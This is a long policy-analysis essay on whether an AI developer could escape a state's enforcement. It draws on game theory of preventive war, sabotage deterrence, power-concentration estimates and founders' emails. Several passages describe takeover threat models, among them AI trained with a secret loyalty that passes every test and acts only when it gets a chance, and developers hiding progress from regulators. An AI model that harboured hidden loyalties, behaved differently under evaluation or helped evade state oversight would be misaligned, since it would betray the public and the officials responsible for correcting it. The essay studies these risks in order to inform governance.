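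Even with complete secrecy, making a weapon takes longer than designing one. The company would have to acquire materials, build production lines and test the results, and outsiders could notice each of these steps. It would then need to produce enough weapons to matter against a large army. A developer that already controlled an automated factory when its lead began would be in a much stronger position than one with only offices and rented data centres.

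Software involves fewer of these delays. A company could in principle find weaknesses in a government's computer networks using only its existing data centres. This makes cyber capability the most plausible way for a purely digital lead to affect a state quickly, although access to a network does not give control of the people and equipment connected to it. One of Cotra's two proposed rules would reduce the advantage by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

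### A state that depends on its supplier

The company might instead sell its AI to the government. Cotra compares this to police needing cars because criminals have cars. If AI makes fraud, hacking and propaganda much more effective, auditors, software developers and police forces will need AI to defend against them. And if one company's systems are far better than the rest, they may be the only ones good enough. In her example, we would have to rely on "*Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

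A government in that position would still have its laws and its army, but both would run on the developer's software. Cotra mainly worries that the company may have trained the software to follow the company's values or its chief executive's orders over the government's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. A model could behave normally in every test and act on its hidden loyalty only when an opportunity came. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers and officials to go along, and could fail if enough of them refused, but a secretly loyal AI in the same posts would go along.

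Training such a model would be very difficult technically, and a company that tried it would risk discovery by its own staff, outside testers or government experts. A government can also avoid depending on one company. An army that buys from three developers of similar quality can drop one that disobeys. This protection lasts only while rivals remain close, so the growing capability gap would weaken it.

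Governments also change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Ministries have to buy a system, test it, retrain staff and rewrite procedures before they depend on it. A takeoff lasting months could be over before most of them had finished. Slow adoption makes sudden dependence less likely, but it brings the risk that a company that adopts its own systems immediately could move ahead of a government still running last year's.

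The same three researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. A suspected flaw in a program can be checked by trying the attack. Getting officials and citizens to obey is a much more open-ended task. If the gap persists, a company could become extraordinarily good at the technical parts of resisting a state but remain mediocre at the political parts.

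Dependence could also grow without a fast takeoff or a single leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and run institutions. As AI takes over these roles, voting and consumer choice could lose influence. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Several competing firms could together cause this through ordinary commercial decisions.

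If a government came to rely mostly on taxes from AI profits, its citizens' influence over it would weaken more directly than its authority over AI companies. The government would have a strong reason to keep collecting those taxes, and a reason to avoid damaging the companies that paid them. A developer might therefore expect lenient treatment, because the government would still be able to punish it but would be less willing to.

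### Collecting from a company that can resist

A state can collect a fine without a company's cooperation, because a court can order the company's bank to hand over the money. If the company ignores an order to switch off a model, the authorities can cut the power to its data centres, arrest its executives and stop new chips from reaching it. A developer that wants to escape enforcement has to protect itself against all of these measures, or persuade the people who would carry them out not to act.

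A developer's staff would make it difficult to defy the state. Its engineers have homes and families in the country, and many would resign rather than help it fight the police. The developer could replace some of them with AI, but its computers would also need electricity, cooling and repairs, which would still come from outside firms that obey the courts.

Companies are far behind governments in economic size. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company just below 1 percent would have to increase its share about 25-fold to match a country with a quarter. Economic size is a crude measure of the ability to resist a court order, but it limits how many chips, weapons and supporters an organisation can buy.

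Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner of a race to human-level AI would gain complete domination over the losers. They are mainly concerned with powerful countries, which begin such a race with armies. A company has no army, so their doubt applies even more strongly to a company. But a government could hardly use nuclear weapons against a company with offices in its own cities, whereas a country that lost the race could threaten the winning country with them. The government would have to rely on police, courts and control of infrastructure, which an AI developer might be better able to disrupt.

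A developer is most likely to gain power over a state that already depends on it. Suppose a government's air defences run on the developer's models. Officials could still order the power company to disconnect the data centres, but that would disable the air defences. The developer would not need to threaten anyone, because officials would already know this. It would be hard to say whether the state was unable or merely unwilling to enforce its rules.

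A company might escape a penalty just by delaying a court case until the company was in a stronger position. That would take much less power than the scenario in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where a small group severely disempowers most people and the new order becomes entrenched. But a government that saw the company gaining strength might act first. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation of AI companies much more likely than a company overpowering nations. Executives would then lose control of their systems to the state.

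### Forethought's estimates

Few people have estimated how likely these outcomes are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The essay was published by Forethought, the research organisation behind *AI-Enabled Coups*. Its estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

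Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, or roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this smaller share is that officials in the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

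These figures are one author's judgments, and their ranges are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Another informed person could reach very different figures with the same method.

A developer could not use the 8 percent directly as its *q*. The estimate covers every AI company over the rest of the century, while *q* covers one company over the few years before a particular penalty is due. The estimate also assumes superintelligence and a solution to alignment, neither of which is certain. These differences suggest a lower *q*, but avoiding a penalty is much easier than controlling the future, which suggests a higher one. If a developer set *q* at 0.08, the $2bn expected penalty in the earlier example would fall only to $1.84bn, and skipping the safety step would still lose it money.

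An alliance with a head of government could protect the developer as well as power of its own would. The state would still be able to punish the developer, but the leader would choose not to, so this route depends on political will and does not belong in *q*. The developer would also lose this protection if the leader left office or changed sides.

### Measurements of automated research

The chain begins with AI speeding up AI research, which companies have started to measure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents in October completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training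 runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which also tracks how many experiments the company's researchers run and how they spend their time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use agents very heavily, at a cost of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI nevertheless describes humans as still central to AI development.

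When agents speed up many research tasks, research as a whole speeds up by less, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose a project consisted of equal tasks done one after another, and agents finished 46 percent of them instantly while people did the rest at the usual speed. The project would run 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.85 times, as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, agents would have to do 90 percent of the work. This calculation leaves out the time people spend on checking and the extra experiments that agents make practical. But it shows why rapid gains in task success may at first have little visible effect on the pace of research, and a large effect once only a few tasks are left for people.

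People still do much of the harder work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments. But available computing power had also grown substantially, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

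Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

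The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a great deal while each further advance takes more work, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements, but it could become outdated quickly.

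METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, tests public models for abilities that matter in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. If that continues, a government might recognise an acceleration in AI progress only after it had begun, and would have less time to respond.

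None of these figures measures a lead. OpenAI's agents improved greatly between March and October, but if other developers' agents improved as much, nobody moved ahead. To judge whether a company is starting to gain a lead, we would need comparable figures from its rivals and from any government with its own AI programme. Even a confirmed lead would be only the first step towards power over a state, since a court could still freeze the company's bank accounts however fast its research was.

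### Measurements of cyber capability

The ability to break into computer networks bears more directly on a conflict with a state. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April.

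This is strong evidence that AI can now do difficult hacking cheaply and that the ability has grown within months. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A government under attack would have people watching for intruders, disconnecting machines and restoring backups. It could also send the police to the company's offices, which was outside the scope of the simulation.

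Breaking into a company's network also falls far short of making a government unable to govern. An attacker might steal documents or interrupt services for a time, but the state could fall back on paper records, older equipment, soldiers and police. A government that had already handed much of its work to AI would find this harder, so the same hacking ability could be more effective against it.

The test also suggests that, for now, a developer's best cyber systems are not hidden from the state. A British government institute had access to both models, with their safeguards off, and could tell other officials what the models could do. At $168 a run, a government can afford to use such a model to look for weaknesses in its own networks, then repair them. It could not do this with a model that the developer kept to itself.

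## Why a state that foresees the shift may act first

If a developer can foresee outgrowing the state, officials may foresee it too, and they can act before it happens. While a government can still enforce its orders, it can make a company stop training a model, or take the company over. A developer that doubts it will ever pay a fine due in 2030 may therefore have more to fear from what its government does in 2027.

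This reply accepts the developer's forecast but disputes that the developer can therefore discount future regulation. If a company is about to become too powerful to regulate, its government has a strong reason to act while it still can, and better evidence for the forecast makes that reason stronger. Scholars of war have long studied the same situation between countries. They call it preventive action when a country that is losing relative power acts before it has lost that power.

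### The commitment problem

Fighting is destructive, so two countries that agree on who would probably win could both do better by settling on roughly that outcome without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a party about to grow stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength later.

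In his model, country A's chance of winning a war is about to rise and will then stay high. In every period A makes a demand, and country B either accepts it or fights. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as it can get without a war, and B knows this. The most A can offer now is everything in dispute for the short time before the balance shifts. If B would get more by fighting from its present position, it attacks. Both would be better off if A could bind itself to modest demands later, but once stronger it would have no reason to keep such a promise.

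Both countries judge each other's strength correctly, and both would like to avoid the losses of a war. B still attacks, because it wants to avoid the peace terms that A will later be able to impose, even if it doesn't expect A to invade. In the same way, a government may have reason to act first if it expects that a company will be able to ignore its rules, without suspecting the company of planning a coup.

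Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise would have been worth little. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

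Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. Let *Δ* be the rise in the growing side's chance of winning, and *d* the share of the disputed value that fighting destroys. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever

*Δ* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If a war would destroy 20 percent of the value, the growing side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to justify the other side acting first. If the war would destroy only 2 percent, a rise of just over 2 points is enough. Enforcing an order against a company at home should destroy far less than a war between great powers, so a much smaller shift in power could justify it.

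Powell finds the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups and civil wars, so the two sides need not be countries. But the shift in power must be large and rapid. He also discusses a model of Fearon's in which each concession weakens the side that makes it. As long as each one changes the balance only a little, the two sides never fight, and the weaker one keeps conceding. A government facing a slow takeoff could lose most of its authority this way without resistance ever seeming worthwhile. A fast takeoff would give it a clearer reason to act, if it noticed in time.

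### A threshold for acting

In these models both sides see the shift coming, whereas a developer and its government may disagree about it. Suppose the state puts the chance of losing its authority over the developer at *s* if it does nothing. It values that authority at *V*, and acting now would cost it *C*. It acts if

*s* × *V* > *C*

With a value of 1,000 and a cost of 50, the state acts when its estimate is above 5 percent. If the cost is 200, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

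| State's estimate | Expected loss from waiting | Acts at a cost of 50? | Acts at a cost of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | No | No |
| 10% | 100 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 300 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the developer puts the chance of the shift at 30 percent. If the state's estimate is 2 percent, the state waits, and the developer is justified in taking 30 percent off future penalties, which reduces the $2bn expected penalty from the earlier example to $1.4bn. If the state's estimate is 10 percent and acting costs 50, the state acts, even though it thinks the shift is only a third as likely as the developer does.

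The developer's reasoning therefore holds only if the state underestimates the shift, sees too many drawbacks in acting, or is unable to act. A developer that bases its confidence in the shift on public evidence has to explain why officials with the same evidence would not give it even a 5 percent chance.

The developer can allow for intervention when it estimates *q*. If it estimates a 30 percent chance of outgrowing a state that leaves it alone, and a 50 percent chance that the state will successfully intervene first, *q* is 15 percent and the expected penalty is $1.7bn. It also has to count the loss from the intervention itself. If intervention would cost the owners $100bn, a 50 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $50bn, far more than any fine now in law.

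But the prospect of this loss makes a developer more careful only if care reduces the chance of intervention. A government alarmed by a company's power might step in however well the company tests its models. The company would then gain nothing by testing, and would have a reason to hurry to get beyond the state's reach before officials acted. Early intervention can deter carelessness in place of the missing fine only if it depends on how developers behave. For instance, officials could leave alone those that test their models and admit inspectors.

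The simple model also treats the decision as now or never, when officials can often wait for better evidence. Take the state with an estimate of 10 percent and a cost of 50, and suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether the shift is coming. If it expects a 90 percent chance of still being able to act then, the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 14.5

This is much less than 50, so the state waits even though its estimate is twice the threshold. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the state is more than about 53 percent confident that it will still be able to act. A government could take the danger seriously, have good reasons to wait, and then find that it had overestimated how long its power would last.

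Doubts about whether intervention would work also raise the threshold. If an order to halt has only a 50 percent chance of preventing the shift, the state must think the shift is more than 10 percent likely before a cost of 50 is worthwhile.

### The incentive to hide progress

A developer that expects to outgrow the state gains by keeping officials' estimate below their threshold for acting. It might keep its best model inside the company or tell officials that automated research is going slowly.

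Fearon describes a similar case before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, partly because Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. The Japanese had no way to correct the Russians' mistake. Russia would not have believed them if they had simply announced their strength, and explaining how they planned to win could have ruined the plan. A company with a workable way to gain power over its government would be in the same position, because officials who understood how it would work could block it.

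In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine shifts in power that come from deliberate military investment. If the investment is perfectly transparent, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the rising state from investing. If the rising state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm secretly and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

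Secrecy could therefore get a developer past the dangerous period or provoke the intervention it was meant to avoid. It also puts harmless developers at risk. Suppose ten developers keep their best systems secret, and officials believe that one of them is about to outgrow the state but cannot tell which. Acting against all ten, at 50 each, would cost 500 and prevent a loss of 1,000, so the state would act, and nine of the ten interventions would be mistakes. A harmless developer would do better to let officials inspect it.

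Developers also have to impress investors. A company that tells shareholders it is about to automate its own research will find it awkward to tell officials that little is happening. Officials may still dismiss the claim as salesmanship, in which case the company can say publicly what it expects without consequences.

### How the race with China raises the cost of acting

A government may believe that a developer is becoming dangerously powerful but fear that stopping it would let China win the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse the view that a country should race to build human-level AI before its rivals. On this view, a government should avoid slowing its own developers with rules and try to slow foreign ones. They note that the American government calls winning the race "imperative" in its AI Action Plan, and that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against particular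 rules, such as those on copyrighted material.

If officials think a halt would give China an advantage worth 150, the loss from acting rises from 50 to 200, and the threshold rises from 5 to 20 percent. A state with an estimate of 10 percent then no longer acts. The developer can therefore prevent a halt by convincing officials that stopping it would be worse than letting it continue, without having to hide its progress or seem harmless.

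Stopping a developer would set a government back in the race, but nationalising it would do less damage because the government could keep its researchers at work. A government afraid of China might even expect a takeover to speed up development. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. A takeover would still cause delays if leading researchers resigned, but an executive who relies on fear of China to protect the company from the government may be giving the government a reason to take it over.

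How much harm a halt would actually do depends on how China would use the extra time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to human-level AI is under way yet, and they argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. If both countries agreed to slow down, and each could check that the other had, most of the extra 150 would disappear.

### Sabotage by foreign states

Even if a developer's own government did nothing, a foreign government might act. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would disable a rival's project to gain overwhelming power through AI, because it would threaten their survival whether it succeeded or its builders lost control of the system. They expect this prospect to discourage anyone from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of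 the nuclear age.

The sabotage could start quietly and escalate. A state might first spy on a developer's staff, then tamper with its training runs so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the developer would struggle to protect itself. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

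Foreign sabotage matters to the developer's calculation because a foreign state needs neither a court nor legal authority over the company to carry it out. Being a private company offers little protection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers, in reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A developer that had broken with its own government might be even more exposed, since it could no longer count on that government's intelligence services and armed forces to defend it.

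Researchers disagree about how likely sabotage is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example also shows a great power accepting a shift it had considered preventing. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of current opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

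Critics have focused on whether the threat could work as stable deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that victims might not know who had attacked them, whereas nuclear deterrence had clearer red lines and better visibility. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

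These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but they should not reassure a developer much. If Debs and Monteiro are right, poor visibility can lead states to attack on suspicion alone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. The doubt about whether sabotage can deny progress is more reassuring, because an attack that delays a project by only a few weeks will not stop the developer from outgrowing the state.

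Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would also change a government's decision about its own developers, because a more resilient state would expect to lose less by waiting and would have less reason to act first.

### Whether the rising side can promise restraint

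If a rising power could convincingly promise not to abuse its strength, the declining side would have no need to act. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The first is that penalties could matter much less to a country after a takeoff, just as fines could matter much less to a developer. The second is that a country's intentions can change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may behave differently once they have overwhelming power.

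A public promise is the simplest option, since breaking it damages the speaker's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain. If a company stood to gain 1,000 by defying its government and would lose 100 in reputation, its promise to obey would not restrain it. Its reputation might also matter less by then, since customers who depended on its systems would find it hard to leave.

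Spending billions up front on safety research would not prove a company's good intentions either. Suppose that intervention would cost any company 100, and that power over the state would be worth 1,000 to a company willing to use it. A law-abiding company would pay up to 100 to avoid intervention, but a company that planned to defy the state would pay up to 1,100. The dishonest company would match any amount the honest one would pay, so officials could not tell them apart by their spending.

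Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where an outside party holds something valuable and can destroy or keep it if its owner breaks the promise. The United States might place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The difficulties are making the stake large enough to matter after an AI boom and preventing a much stronger America from taking it back by force.

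A more ambitious approach is to make the abuse impossible. American developers could train their AI systems to refuse any request to violate another country's sovereignty, and could write this rule into the model specification, the document that describes how a system should behave. Current training methods do not make refusals reliable. Other countries would also need to verify that no secret system lacked the rule, and that a system with the rule would not help build a successor without it. A company could adopt a similar rule about obeying lawful orders, but its government would have the same trouble verifying it, because the company could train another model without the rule.

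Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is sure that America both will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it, reassurance may take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort. They are more hopeful where the rival is uncertain. In the threshold example, a company that lowered the state's estimate from 10 percent to 4 percent would avoid intervention without proving it was harmless. The reassurance might also need to last only until the state caught up.

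Mild restrictions could make a company's good behaviour more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising one is friendly. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, the evidence is good enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. This is an argument for governments to place moderate controls on every frontier developer, rather than choose between leaving developers completely free and seizing them.

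### From states to companies

Countries cannot rely on each other's promises partly because no court can enforce them, while a company can sign a contract with its government that a court will enforce. But if the company promises to remain obedient after a takeoff, the state may by then be too weak to enforce that promise, just as it may be too weak to collect a distant fine.

A company can offer better guarantees than a country can, though. Its chips and offices are already on some government's territory, where they work much like an escrow that the company never agreed to. Fearon points out that a rising power may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. A developer could give the government its best models as soon as its own staff had them, or let officials control a switch that cut power to its data centres. Either measure would reduce the shift,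 so officials would not have to trust a promise. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would hand over comparable control to outsiders, but a company already accepts outside control over much of its business.

The models, however, treat a state as a single decision-maker that acts as soon as the calculation favours it. An actual government needs legal grounds, and a judge is unlikely to accept that a 6 percent chance of losing authority justifies seizing a company. Ministers may disagree, and the company can lobby all of them. So although a data centre is physically easy to cut off, acting against a company at home may be much harder politically.

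The government also has a commitment problem. It may promise to leave alone any developer that reports its progress honestly, then decide to take over once it knows how close the developer is to outgrowing the state. Ministers also cannot bind their successors to the promise. A developer that expects the promise to be broken has a reason to stay silent even if it does not want to defy anyone, and its silence gives officials another reason to suspect it.

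## What AI developers say they expect

AI executives often talk about how fast the technology will advance and which company will win. They rarely discuss whether a government could still make the winner obey, and readers can easily mistake a prediction about speed or competition for one about the state's power.

### Four beliefs about the future

The table separates four beliefs by what each one, taken alone, would mean for a large fine due in three years.

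| Belief | What the developer would expect of the fine |
|---|---|
| Takeoff will be fast | The rule may be out of date, but the state can still collect |
| My company will lead | The company will be richer, so paying will hurt less |
| The leader will be out of its rivals' reach | No competitor will catch up, but a court can still enforce the fine |
| The leader will be out of the state's reach | Nobody can make the leader pay |

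Only the last belief raises *q*, the chance that no state can enforce the penalty. The developer must also expect to be the company that outgrows the state, because it would get no protection from a rival doing so.

Suppose an executive thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a fast takeoff. If one happens, she gives her company a 50 percent chance of leading it and, if it leads, a 60 percent chance of moving out of its rivals' reach. Even if all of that happens, she gives the company only a 5 percent chance of escaping the state. Her *q* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 1.2 percent, which lowers the $2bn expected penalty in the earlier example by $24m. She could sincerely tell investors that rivals might soon be unable to catch her company, and still expect it to pay its fines.

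Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect governments to control whoever builds it.

### Emails between OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders discussed some of these questions in private emails, which became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, some emails came out through the court case, and OpenAI released others in blog posts in March and December 2024.

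In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was worried about Google too, and feared that a winner might rule everyone else. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a 2016 email in which he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email shows what Musk thought of DeepMind, but it is a poor guide to what DeepMind's own leaders expected.

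In a July 2017 email published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He predicted that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years. He wanted OpenAI to secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware so that it could influence the conditions in which AGI first appeared.

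Sutskever thought AGI might arrive suddenly, and he hoped OpenAI would build it. Some of his other predictions were much too early. He expected robotics to be completely solved within three years and thought less than $10bn of hardware would be enough for AGI. Anthropic alone has now committed about 90 times that amount to infrastructure.

Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit company from 2018. The third stage was a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. Brockman apparently expected the work to end up under a government, or at least in partnership with one, which is nearly the opposite of expecting to escape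 the state.

The best-known email dates from September 20, 2017, when the founders were negotiating over control of the planned for-profit company. Musk had asked to be majority owner and chief executive. A week earlier he had proposed a board of about twelve people, or sixteen if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". In the email, Sutskever and Brockman objected that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, might create one.

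Of all the early documents, this email comes closest to stating the belief that the leader will be out of the state's reach. A dictator has to be stronger than the courts and the police, so the two founders must have thought that whoever controlled AGI might overpower governments as well as rivals. But they raised this as a danger that a better company structure could prevent. They gave no probability or date, and they did not mention regulators or penalties. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because it "seemed so hubristic" to do so. Since they had given it so little thought, the expectation of outgrowing the state was probably not their reason for taking risks.

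Musk soon lost confidence that OpenAI would lead. In January 2018 he told his colleagues that it was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. By December he put its chance of being relevant at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. By 2024 OpenAI was calling itself the leading AI research laboratory.

OpenAI chose which emails to include in its post, blacked out some passages, and used the emails to argue that Musk had wanted control for himself. But the founders were writing to each other about decisions they had to make, so the emails are better evidence of their private expectations than a speech or an interview.

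### The "light cone" and the 2023 pitch to investors

In 2019, Altman explained why OpenAI had just capped its investors' profits. He said that if OpenAI built AGI, it could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have so much. In physics, the light cone is everything that light leaving here could ever reach. Without the context of the profit cap, the phrase sounds like a plan to own everything. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) quotes it to show how much some people expect of AI.

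The remark shows that Altman thought OpenAI might lead and that the leader might end up with almost all the value AI creates, but not that he expected the company to escape the law. A company can be extremely rich and still obey the courts. A limit on investors' profits is also useful only if someone will be able to enforce it.

A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on ordinary institutions surviving. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites reports that the two companies set a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100bn in profits. Accountants would have to measure those profits, and courts would have to settle any disputes about them. This is only weak evidence of what the executives privately expected, because lawyers might have written the same clause regardless.

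In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Amadori and colleagues quote this line, from a pitch document reported by TechCrunch, when describing the view that a lead in AI could become impossible to overcome. Since Anthropic was asking for money, the line also implies that Anthropic would be one of the leaders. But it does not concern governments. It also refers to "companies" in the plural, and a government that can buy from several leading developers is harder for any one of them to overpower.

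Most of those models now exist, so the prediction can be partly checked. In Cotra's 2026 account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still within a few months of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". If the prediction was that existing rivals would fall hopelessly behind, that has not happened yet. If it was only that new companies would be unable to join the leaders, a close race among the same three companies fits it well. The later cycles have barely begun.

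Investors in 2023 did not value Anthropic as if they fully believed the pitch. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) supposes that AGI would be worth $100tn a year, and that Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of capturing a tenth of this for ten years. The company should then have been worth

0.1 × 0.1 × $100tn × 10 = $10tn

before any discount for the wait. Its actual valuation was about $4bn, less than a thousandth of that.

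Anthropic's implied value is now about $1.5tn. On the same assumptions about the size of the prize, that would correspond to at most a 1.5 percent chance of winning it, and less if Anthropic's other business is worth anything. Investors have become more optimistic about the company, but a high share price is not a sign that they expect it to escape the state. A share is a legal claim, and shareholders could not make Anthropic pay them if the courts lost their power over it.

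### What Amodei and Altman say now

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei counted AI companies among those that might use AI to seize power, though he ranked them below several kinds of government. He acknowledged that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company. He wrote that these companies have data centres, frontier models and the most expertise in using them, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei therefore takes seriously the possibility that a company could overpower a state, but he does not predict that Anthropic will.

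Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) concentrates on timing. He expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trend of the last decade continues for another year or two. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to this level. He lists the balance of power between state and society among five policy areas that need rethinking.

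A developer that wanted to disregard future laws could be encouraged by that timetable. Amodei instead asks for binding rules soon. He wants the government to require testing and audits of frontier models, as it does for airplanes, and to block or reverse the release of any model that falls short. He evidently thinks the government could still enforce such rules if it acted now. He may also think it would be too late in a few years. That would be a reason for urgency, and it is compatible with a fairly high *q* for distant penalties.

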